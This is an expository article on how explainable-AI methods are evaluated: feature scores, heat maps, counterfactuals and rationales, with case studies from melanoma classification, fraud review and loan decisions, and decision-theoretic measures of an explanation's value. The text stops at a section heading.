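# Purpose and Audience in Evaluations of Explainable AI, and How Far the Results Generalise

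## What an evaluation of an AI explanation tests

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people information about why a model produced a particular output. Most modern models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs using a vast number of learned values that mean nothing to a person who reads them. The wish for explanations is older than these networks. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, trace it to the expert systems of the early 1980s, when explanations were traces of a program's own reasoning and made sense mainly to its designers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) dates the modern field to 2016, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme on the subject and the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has provisions on explaining automated decisions.

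An explanation method is any procedure that produces such information, for example a coloured map over an image or a list of scores. The methods differ considerably in what they show people, and one model can illustrate the differences. It is a classifier that takes a close-up photograph of a mole and returns a probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Such classifiers can score well for bad reasons. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a certified network whose melanoma scores rose when the skin had surgical pen marks. With the marks present, its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

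### The main kinds of explanation

Feature scores assign a number to each part of the input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many copies of the photograph with some patches hidden, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each patch's score is its weight in that linear model. SHAP, also widely used, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a total. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this lesion and its average output. If the average is 0.10 and the output for this lesion is 0.80, the patches' scores add up to 0.70, though some may be negative.

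Grad-CAM, a common heat-map technique, identifies the regions of the photograph that raised the melanoma score and colours them, so the doctor might see red over the lower edge of the mole. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that Grad-CAM may mark broad regions instead of precise structures, and that other heat maps can change substantially after tiny changes to the image. The doctor also has to work out why the red area matters, which *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes as an opening for confirmation bias. A doctor who sees red over an irregular border will tend to suppose that the irregularity raised the score, when the colour of the same spot may have done so.

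Similar cases are photographs from the training data that the model represents internally in much the same way as the new photograph. The doctor sees them with their diagnoses. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) notes that similar cases are popular and easy to produce, but can mislead when the training data cover some kinds of case much better than others.

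A counterfactual is a changed input that would have received a different output, such as the same mole with less pigment, now scored as harmless. Rahman and colleagues made such images with a generator that has one control for each of seven structures on a dermatologists' checklist. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers that they had trained on one public dataset. But as measured by a separately trained model, it increased the blue-white veil over the lesion more than it increased the pigmentation. So even when a counterfactual correctly shows that the score would change, a viewer can misjudge which visible change caused it.

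Concept-based explanations use clinical terms instead of highlighting patches of an image. One way to produce them is to build a classifier that first predicts named features and then derives the diagnosis from them. For melanoma, it might list asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and an atypical pigment network. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* reports that these were among the concepts its system predicted most often for melanoma. If a classifier has no such step, researchers can look for the direction in its internal activations that separates images with a concept from random images, then measure how sensitive the prediction is to changes in that direction.

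The last type of explanation is the written rationale, a sentence or paragraph of reasons, now often written by a language model, such as "the irregular border and the range of colours suggest melanoma". Written rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they may have little to do with the model's computation. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from justification, an argument that the output is correct. A fluent rationale may be only a justification, which need not reflect how the model reached its output.

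### Three levels of evaluation

Looking convincing is a poor test of these displays because any of them can do it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the better tests into three levels by how much of the real situation each one keeps.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy measure, which stands in for the outcome of interest because it is cheaper or easier to obtain. One such measure is the number of features in an explanation, on the assumption that shorter explanations are clearer. Tests of faithfulness are also functionally grounded. For example, a researcher can scramble the classifier's learned weights and check that the heat map changes, as it should if it depends on what the model has learned. Rahman and colleagues point out that some heat maps do not change.

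Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks. The participants can be members of the public, who are cheaper and more numerous than dermatologists. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three such tasks:

- choosing the better of two explanations;
- predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, which measures simulatability;
- saying what would have to change in the input for the model to give some other output.

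In the prediction task the right answer is whatever the model would say, even where the model is wrong about the mole.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. For example, dermatologists diagnose patients, and the researcher counts how often they are right. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with human-written explanations, and they accept a shorter version of the task when the full one would take too long. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, falls towards this end of the scale. It compares three forms of output from one skin-cancer network as decision support for human raters.

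Evaluations that use simplified tasks or no human subjects depend on evidence from evaluations closer to real use. For example, a count of features is informative only if someone has already shown that people do better with fewer of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore ask that the claim match the evaluation. Researchers who say that a method will help dermatologists should test it on dermatologists' work or on something close to it.

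Practice falls short of this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The authors claimed to evaluate faithfulness in 56% of the papers, and 11% included a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but errors at that rate would not close the gap. Their survey leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

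### Purpose and audience

Even when an explanation is tested with real users, the result depends on who they are and what they need it for. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a heat map on a cancer image that highlights the name of the hospital. The heat map describes the model accurately, because the model has learned to use the hospital as a clue. This helps a developer who wants to repair the model, but it doesn't tell a patient how serious the tumour is.

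Gilpin and colleagues treat purpose and audience as separate requirements. The purpose, what the explanation is meant to let someone do, determines what information it must contain, while the audience determines the vocabulary and level of detail. Either can change while the other stays fixed. A dermatologist may study counterfactual images to decide whether to remove one patient's mole, or to find out what a classifier relies on in general, as in the audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. According to Rahman and colleagues, that audit covered five classifiers and found that they used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. These findings are valuable to a hospital choosing a product, but may be of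 little help in deciding whether to remove a particular mole. A dermatologist, a family doctor and the patient may all share the purpose of making that decision and still need quite different explanations.

There is no agreed list of purposes. Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas drew up one from EU law in CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe. They found five:

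- contestability, so that a person can challenge a decision;
- empowerment, so that people and businesses know enough about a system to influence how it treats them;
- control over system performance, so that providers test and disclose a system's weaknesses and its operators know its limits;
- evaluation of individual results, so that a human overseer can catch a bad output;
- transparency of public administration.

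Maxwell and Dumas also identified four kinds of recipient: data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges or auditors who examine it, usually afterwards. They wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and their list of purposes reflects that context. They left out improving models and advancing science because they thought market forces generally take care of both. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) started from research surveys instead and also arrived at five purposes. Two are improving the model and teaching people something new. The other three are knowing when to rely on the AI, getting advice one can act on, and engaging with a system. Each of the five has its own measure of success.

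Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers and drew from them eight design goals, which they grouped by audience. The goals for "AI novices" are to understand how a system works, to trust and rely on it, to notice bias, and to know what personal data it uses. The goals for "data experts" are to inspect a model, and to tune it or choose between several. The goals for "AI experts" are to understand a model's internals and to debug it. They say that the goals overlap and that the grouping is partly for convenience.

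A dermatologist is hard to place in this scheme. The "data experts" include subject specialists without technical knowledge of machine learning, so a dermatologist who analyses research data belongs in the same group as data scientists. The same dermatologist, using a finished product in a clinic, fits the description of an AI novice. The difficulty is that "expert" covers both domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject the model is used on (here dermatology), and AI expertise, which is knowledge of how machine-learning models work. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish the two, and their descriptions apply to the skin clinic roughly as follows.

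| Person | Domain expertise | AI expertise | What the explanation may be for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | High | Usually low | Weighing a diagnosis, comparing similar patients |
| Patient | Usually low | Usually low | Understanding the risk, deciding what to do next |
| Engineer | Some | High | Finding and fixing faults |
| Auditor or regulator | Varies | Some, mainly on how data and algorithms interact | Reviewing many past cases, tracing responsibility |

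A result for "novices" therefore means little unless the researchers say what the participants were new to. First-year medical students and most machine-learning engineers are novices in dermatology, while a senior dermatologist is usually a novice in machine learning. There is no reason to assume that the same explanation will suit all three groups.

### Methods without a purpose

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that many inventors of new explanation methods do not name both a purpose and an audience. Their caricature of a typical paper begins with the claims that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust, transparency or finding bugs. It then presents some formalism, attractive pictures that match what the reader would expect, and a self-designed benchmark on which the new method performs best. It remains unclear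 who would use the pictures and under what conditions they would help.

Freiesleben and König think an explanation method needs a stated purpose. Explainability has no widely accepted definition, so in their view only a purpose connects a method with the real world. Their example is a counterfactual for someone who has received an unwelcome decision from an algorithm. If the aim is to show that person how to get a better outcome, the counterfactual should leave age alone, since nobody can become younger. If the aim is to contest the decision, a change of age may be the right thing to show, because it could expose discrimination. It makes no sense to ask which explanation is better without first fixing the purpose.

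The figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues partly support this charge. Of the papers, 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined any objective for the explanation. But 76% demonstrated or discussed some concrete downstream impact, which is evidence against the strongest form of the charge. Most papers mention a use, but far fewer define it precisely or test it with people.

A defender of the field can answer that basic research often comes before any use, and that deep learning's methods came before its theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who side with the critics, accept much of this. They mainly criticise methods that promise to help someone, not work on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. They do not think the history of deep learning excuses the methods that promise help. Deep learning researchers could see from rising predictive accuracy that a new method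 was an advance, and explainability has no comparably clear signal.

The defence seems sound for a paper on what the layers of a skin-lesion classifier compute, which doesn't need to involve dermatologists. It fails once the authors also claim that their method will help dermatologists, because they have then named a purpose and an audience, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim applies.

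Freiesleben and König make two concessions. They accept that one method may serve several purposes, provided its authors show, or at least clearly motivate, how it serves one of them. They also accept that a purely formal evaluation can be enough where earlier studies have tested that type of explanation on people. Both concessions raise the question of which purposes and audiences a study's findings apply to. A formal evaluation can rely on an earlier study only if the earlier result holds for the new users and the new task. And a method with several possible uses may succeed at one and fail at another. For example, heat maps might help engineers identify classifiers that respond to surgical ink, without helping dermatologists diagnose better or patients decide whether to seek a second opinion.

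## How the purpose determines what is measured

To turn a purpose into a measure, researchers have to decide who acts, what that person does with the explanation, what should improve, and which control to compare the result with. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends that developers write down which action each piece of information in an explanation should lead to, then check whether users take that action. The choice of measure and control is just as important, as a study of credit card fraud illustrates.

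### A case from fraud detection

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review orders for an online merchant. A model gives each order a risk score. The merchant's system automatically approves orders with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and the analysts review most of the rest. They can approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the score and used colours to show whether each pushed the score towards or away from fraud. The explanations were meant to help the analysts decide better and faster.

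Amarasinghe and colleagues still had to define "better". An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same merchant and analysts, had measured accuracy on a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, although the true share among reviewed orders was 15%. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though some cost a merchant more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the percentage of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Under their assumptions, blocking a genuine $100 order costs $80, made up of $50 for an even chance of losing the sale and $30 for a one-in-ten chance of losing future business worth $300. Letting a fraudulent $100 order through costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud.

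| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, risk score and SHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, risk score and LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |

Adding SHAP explanations to the risk score made no significant difference to accuracy or revenue and slowed the analysts' decisions by 16 seconds. With only the order data as a control, the study would have missed this. Accuracy was five points higher and decisions were 12 seconds faster with the score and SHAP than with the order data alone, but the score on its own had already produced those gains. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that a study by Lundberg and colleagues lacked an AI-only control. It compared anaesthetists using a model and its SHAP explanations with anaesthetists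 using neither, so it cannot show whether the explanations added anything to the predictions.

The choice of measure also matters, because two reasonable definitions of a good decision can rank the same explanation first and last. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it. Neither difference from the AI-only control was statistically significant, so the results are not evidence that LIME does harm. The study had only three analysts. They saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for part of the change in speed.

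### One formula and five measures

The measures that Kenny and colleagues define for their five purposes all follow one pattern:

M(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)]

Here ξ is the explanation and X is what the explanation is meant to improve. X⁺ is X after someone has interacted with the explanation, and φ is a score for X, such as accuracy. E is the average over pairs of a person (H) and an AI system (AI), drawn from a target population that Kenny and colleagues call ρ.

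| Purpose | What researchers score | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | The AI system, after a person has changed it | E[φ(AI⁺)] |
| Teaching a person | The person, working without the AI | E[φ(H⁺)] |
| Calibrating reliance | The decisions of the person and the AI together | E[φ(HAI⁺)] |
| Recommending an action | Whether the person acts, and what they gain | E[Follows × Benefit] |
| Engagement | How much the person uses the system | E[Engagement] |

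When the purpose is to improve the model, a developer uses the explanation to change the model, and researchers then test the changed model. Kenny and colleagues' example is a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a classifier's training data using one of three dashboards. One dashboard described the data, one described the model and one did both. The combined dashboard led to the most accurate retrained model. Every group saw some explanation, though, so the result doesn't show how well the professionals would have done without any.

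When an explanation is meant to teach, the evaluation measures how well people apply what they learned without help. Warren and colleagues taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol content and then tested them on new cases. People who had learned from counterfactual explanations got 63.6% right, against 61.4% for those who had read causal explanations and 59.0% for those who had seen no explanation. An explanation could do well on this measure and still be useless to an engineer, because the test doesn't require anyone to find a fault in the model.

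When an evaluation tests reliance, the person makes the final decision and the score is the quality of the joint decisions. The score is not how often the person agrees with the AI, since agreement is harmful when the AI is wrong. It is easy to choose the wrong control. When Kenny and colleagues adapted a study by Chen and colleagues, their control had no AI advice. They acknowledge that comparing against it measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. The anaesthetists' study has the same problem.

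The measure for recommended actions multiplies "follows", which is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 if not, by the benefit to that person. Its average therefore equals the share of people who follow the advice times the average benefit among those who do. The score is zero if nobody follows the advice or if it helps nobody who does. Researchers often measure only one of the two quantities. Tominaga and colleagues asked people in Japan to imagine that a lender had rejected them, and to rate how willing they would be to carry out various plans to get the loan. Willingness tended to fall as the plans demanded larger changes. Nobody carried out a plan, and the study didn't measure benefit, so Kenny and colleagues had to treat benefit as a constant.

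Engagement may be the purpose most likely to conflict with the user's interests. Herlocker and colleagues tested 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation and asked people how likely they were to see the film. Explanations based on the ratings of similar users did best. But according to Gedikli and colleagues, Bilgic and Mooney later found that such explanations promote items well but make it harder for users to judge how good an item is. A streaming service that wants more viewing and a viewer who wants to avoid bad films could therefore rank the same explanations differently.

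### The audience is part of the measure

The formula averages over a population, so an explanation has no score until someone specifies who will use it and with which AI systems. Suppose two banks compare a detailed explanation with a simple one for the same purpose, using the same task and scoring rule. The detailed explanation raises the accuracy of loan officers with statistical training by 6 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 2, while the simple one raises everyone's by 1. If half of a bank's officers have the training, the detailed explanation raises average accuracy by 2 points and scores higher. If only one in ten has it, the detailed explanation lowers average accuracy by 1.2 points and the simple one scores higher.

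The AI systems in the population matter in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' reliance study, the AI was right in about 62.5% of the cases that participants saw, so there were many errors that an explanation could help them notice. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes far fewer errors, and an explanation that makes people more sceptical of it could do more harm than good. A study that uses one model and one group of participants samples only a small part of ρ, even if its report refers to "users" and "AI" in general.

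### Ranking explanations for two purposes

Kenny and colleagues recommend ranking several explanations for each purpose by their scores on that purpose's measure, and including a no-explanation control in the ranking. The control matters because all the explanations may be worse than no explanation, as they were for speed in the fraud study.

Suppose a bank has three ways of explaining its loan model. The first is a counterfactual, which tells a rejected applicant that the model would have approved a loan €2,000 smaller. The second is a set of feature scores for income, debts and other entries on the application. The third is a set of similar past applicants with their repayment records. The bank wants to help rejected applicants succeed next time and to help its engineers improve the model. The numbers in this table are invented.

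| Explanation | Applicants who follow the advice | Average rise in their chance of approval | Score for advice | Model accuracy after the engineers' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 50% | 60 points | 30 | 81.5% |
| Feature scores | 30% | 40 points | 12 | 83% |
| Similar cases | 20% | 25 points | 5 | 85% |
| None | 10% | 10 points | 1 | 81% |

The counterfactual is the best explanation for applicants because it names one step they can take. It is the least useful of the three to the engineers, who learn little from one small change to one application. The similar cases help the engineers most, since they could reveal, for example, that several past loans have the wrong repayment record, but they leave an applicant to guess what to do. The two rankings are exact opposites, although all three explanations beat the control for both purposes. Adding the two scores together would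 identify the best explanation overall only if the bank first decided how many points of accuracy are worth one point of an applicant's chances.

Kenny and colleagues put more weight on the ranking than on the raw scores, partly because they want to know whether language models can stand in for human participants, and rankings are easier to reproduce. A bank deciding what to build also needs to know the size of the difference, because a method that scores only half a point higher may not be worth its cost.

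### Which qualities people want, and when

Tests like these are expensive, and a cheaper approach is to ask people which qualities an explanation needs for a given use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, did this with two surveys. From earlier literature they drew 12 criteria, including:

- faithfulness;
- completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the AI uses;
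- stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations;
- translucence, meaning that the explanation is open about its own limits;
- communication of the AI's uncertainty;
- comprehensibility;
- interactivity, meaning that users can ask follow-up questions;
- personalisation to the user's needs and preferences.

They also defined six usage contexts: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting decisions, adjusting how a system behaves, learning about a subject, and auditing.

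The first survey had 35 experts on explainable AI, almost all researchers. Each considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, and rated the importance of every criterion in each context on a five-point scale. The second had 32 crowd workers with experience of financial investment. They rated only an investment assistant, and skipped model improvement because few of them were likely to have done it. Before starting, they did a short exercise on each criterion, choosing the better of two explanations of a film recommendation.

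Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, followed by translucence and uncertainty. But the ratings varied by context, as these averages for both groups combined show.

| Criterion | Assessing the AI | Supporting decisions | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

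The experts' ratings of completeness varied most with the purpose of the explanation. Completeness mattered more for auditing than for deciding a single case, because an auditor has to check everything the model uses, whereas someone deciding a single case mostly doesn't need to understand the whole system, as one expert remarked. Comprehensibility mattered less for auditing than for single decisions, probably because auditors can take their time. Stability was the top criterion for learning about a subject and the second, after faithfulness, for improving a model.

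The groups disagreed about interactivity and personalisation. For decision support, the experts rated interactivity highest of all, at 4.29, while the crowd workers gave it 3.81. For adjusting a system, the crowd workers rated personalisation at 4.09 and the experts at 2.94. Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagine users questioning the system, while users would prefer to get a suitable explanation straight away.

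The statistics support some of these findings better than others. Among the experts, the relative importance of the criteria varied significantly with the context. The two groups also differed significantly in how they rated the criteria overall, but the tests found no significant difference in how their ratings shifted between contexts, so the disagreement about interactivity in decision support is tentative. Small gaps near the top of a list mean little, because the appendices to *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* show that the experts' overall ratings for faithfulness and translucence were statistically indistinguishable. The experts' ratings did not vary significantly between the five applications, but with about seven experts for each, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

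The main limitation is that a rating of importance is an opinion about an imagined task, which a larger survey would not change. Such ratings can't show that people perform better when an explanation has the quality they asked for, or how much of that quality is enough. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not match effects on actual perceptions and behaviour. The fraud analysts give reason for caution, since they reported more confidence with explanations but made no better decisions.

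This limits one use that Liao and colleagues propose for their results. They suggest scoring an explanation method on every criterion, weighting each score by the criterion's importance in a context, and adding up the results to see where the method fits. Suppose a method scores perfectly on comprehensibility and uncertainty, and zero on completeness and stability. With the combined ratings for those four criteria as weights, it would get 54% of the possible total for decision support and 48% for auditing. The total is lower for auditing, as it should be, but a zero on completeness could make an audit worthless, and a weighted sum lets other strengths make up for it. The ratings seem more useful for deciding what to test first than for choosing a method.

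### The case for shared measures

Critics can object that purpose-specific measures are slow and costly, and that their results are hard to compare. A hospital, for example, cannot compare its own results with a merchant's lost revenue. By contrast, any laboratory can calculate automatic measures, such as faithfulness scores, for any suitable method. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Unifying VXAI*, which reviews 362 publications and sorts their automatic measures into 41 groups. They still regard tests with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help people, but they point out that human ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, and that people cannot tell whether a strange heat map comes from a bad explanation or a bad model.

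Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only 11.8% had evaluated them with a user study, and another 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. An easy-to-use common measure would appeal to them, but they wanted explanations for different purposes: 58.8% to understand patterns in data, 52.9% to debug models and 8.8% to comply with regulations. A shared measure lets them compare methods only for the purpose it tracks.

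Even faithfulness, the most popular candidate for a shared measure, has several definitions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the three, sufficiency, is the drop in the model's score when it sees only the features that the explanation names, and a small drop counts as faithful. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop when those features are removed, and a large drop counts as faithful.

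An invented loan application shows how they can conflict. The model gives the applicant a risk score of 0.9. The form lists high debts, a low monthly salary and, in a separate box, a low annual income. The model treats the salary and the annual income as equally good evidence of low earnings. One explanation cites the salary and another cites the debts.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
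|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| High debts | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The salary is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.3 with only the salary kept and by 0.5 with only the debts kept. The debts are more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score by 0.3, while removing the salary changes nothing as long as the annual income is still there. Both calculations are correct. An engineer who wants to know which field the bank could drop from its form needs comprehensiveness, while someone checking whether the stated reason could support the refusal by itself needs sufficiency.

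Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle such choices, which have to depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to show applicants where they fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among groups of features. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to another definition of faithfulness. They conclude that the rules and purposes of the notice justify parts of it but leave other parts undecided.

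Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep automatic measures but treat each one as a hypothesis about a particular task, rather than seek a single universal benchmark. If engineers find more faults when they use explanations that score well on stability, laboratories can use stability as a proxy for usefulness in debugging. Using stability scores to choose explanations for loan applicants would require a separate test.

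## When an explanation can improve a decision at all

Before paying for tests with real users, it helps to know whether a decision leaves any room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows how to calculate this with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The paper values an explanation only by how much it improves a specified decision. Its benchmark is an ideal agent, a hypothetical decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information.

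### The ideal agent and the biopsy

A decision problem consists of actions, states, a utility function, a prior and a signal. In the medical example that Guo, Ustun and Hullman use, the doctor's two possible actions are to order a biopsy or not. The state is whether the patient has the disease, which the doctor doesn't know for sure. The utility function scores each combination of action and state, and the prior is the probability of disease before the doctor knows anything about this patient. The signal is whatever the doctor sees before deciding, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation.

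A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, so its expected score equals the patient's risk of disease. Doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount, *e*, between 0 and 1. An ideal doctor therefore orders a biopsy whenever the risk of disease is above *e*. The more dangerous the procedure, the higher *e* should be.

The ideal agent knows how often each signal occurs with each state. After seeing a signal, the agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's average score with a signal V is

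R(V) = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]]

where a is the action, s is the state and u is the utility. Without a signal, the agent has to treat every patient alike, and scores R(∅), the expected utility of the best single action. The difference, R(V) − R(∅), is the value of the information in V.

Suppose 30% of patients have the disease, and a sign on the X-ray divides all the patients into two equal groups with risks of 60% and 0%.

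| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score without the sign | 0.50 (no biopsies) | 0.70 (no biopsies) |
| Score in the high-risk group | 0.60 (biopsy) | 0.70 (no biopsy) |
| Score in the other group | 0.50 (no biopsy) | 0.70 (no biopsy) |
| Average score with the sign | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Value of the sign | 0.05 | 0 |

When *e* is 0.7, even a 60% risk is too low to justify a biopsy, so the sign cannot change what the doctor should do, although it is as good a clue to the disease as before. An explanation that drew attention to the sign might therefore help in a hospital where biopsies are safe and be useless in one where they are riskier. The sign is worth most, 0.15, when *e* is 0.3, because a doctor without it would have no reason to prefer one action over the other.

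Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) reach a similar view from philosophy in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They hold that an explanation is good to the extent that it raises the listener's expected utility, given what the listener already knows and has to decide. In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of four equally likely accounts of how such fires start, so they are equally informative. But the neighbour is wondering whether to replace their own roof, and only the first answer helps with that decision.

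### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

The neighbour learns something new because the speaker knows more about fires. An explanation method is in a different position, since it computes its output from material that the user may already have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal agent. Call the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. The argument has four steps:

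1. The method computes Z from X and Ŷ, so the same features and prediction always give the same explanation.
2. An agent who has X and Ŷ, and no limit on computing power, already knows what Z will be.
3. Seeing Z therefore leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged: P(s | X, Ŷ, Z) = P(s | X, Ŷ).
4. With the same probabilities, the agent picks the same action and gets the same score.

So R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ), which is their Proposition 1. This also holds for LIME, which uses some random sampling, because the randomness is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. If X contains everything the model used, the prediction is redundant too, by the same reasoning, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X).

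Explanations can still be useful, but any benefit has to come from the limits of the people who use them. A radiologist may have every pixel of an X-ray on the screen and still miss a faint shadow. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a parallel example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original text for someone with unlimited computing power, but ordinary readers can use only the original. Decryption adds no information in the classical theory, yet it creates information that a limited reader can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops another measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and processing can increase that measure too.

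Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe three kinds of limited decision-maker. A misinformed one reads the features imperfectly, like the radiologist who misses the shadow, and gains if the explanation is easier to read. A misoptimising one has the right probabilities but chooses carelessly, and gains if the explanation helps show when to trust the prediction. An uninformed one does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the disease, and so cannot judge whether the area highlighted by a heat map matters. Only an explanation that directly conveys something about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, could help this person. A heat map that helps an ordinary expert may also be redundant for an ideal one, who has none of these limitations.

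The proposition holds only if the agent already has the features the model uses. If the model uses a blood test result that the doctor has not seen, an explanation that mentions the result can inform even an ideal doctor. The model must also be fixed. An auditor trying to find out which of two models produced a text doesn't know which internal calculations took place, so an explanation based on those calculations can provide information that the input and output do not.

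### Three values and the data they need

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use this starting point to define three quantities. The theoretical value is the most anyone could gain from the features over using the prior alone. It depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation method. If it is close to zero, no explanation of those features can much improve the decisions of a person who already uses the prior sensibly.

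The human-complementary value is the part of that gain people do not already achieve. To estimate it, researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation and give them to the ideal agent as a signal. This separates information people lack from information they use poorly. For example, a doctor who ordered biopsies for exactly the wrong patients would score very badly, but the ideal agent could reverse every decision and do very well.

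The behavioural value of an explanation is its causal effect on real people. It is the average utility of people who have the features, the prediction and the explanation, minus that of an AI-only control group, who have only the features and the prediction.

In the biopsy example with *e* at 0.5, suppose that doctors without an explanation order biopsies for 90% of the high-risk group and 10% of the other group, and that an explanation changes these figures to 95% and 5%. Suppose also that, within each group, their choices are unrelated to who is ill. The explanation then raises their average score from 0.520 to 0.535.

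| Quantity | Calculation | Data needed | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(X) − R(∅) | Past cases with features and true states | 0.05 |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(people's decisions) | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation | 0.03 |
| Behavioural value | Average utility with the explanation minus average utility without it | An experiment that assigns the explanation at random | 0.015 |

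With the explanation, the doctors gained 0.015, half of the 0.03 they had been missing. A researcher who saw only the behavioural value might call 0.015 negligible, or might blame the explanation for a limit that comes from the decision itself.

The behavioural value can also be negative, although an ideal agent can always ignore a useless signal. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen with AI recommendations. They calculate the benefit of AI help as the value of its new information minus a penalty for the way people use it. One cause of the penalty is double-counting. Suppose a patient's risk is 30%, and a visible sign doubles the odds of disease, which raises the risk to 46%. The AI relies on the same sign, but the doctor treats its recommendation as independent evidence and doubles the odds again, to a risk of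 63%. With *e* at 0.5, the doctor therefore orders a biopsy with an expected score of 0.46 instead of accepting 0.50. Amin and colleagues find that, in their model, people who double-count still gain when the AI's evidence overlaps little with their own, but a weak AI with moderate overlap makes their decisions worse. The paper does not study explanations. A heat map over a sign that the doctor had already noticed might encourage the same mistake, or might prevent it by revealing that the AI relied on that sign.

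### Chest X-rays

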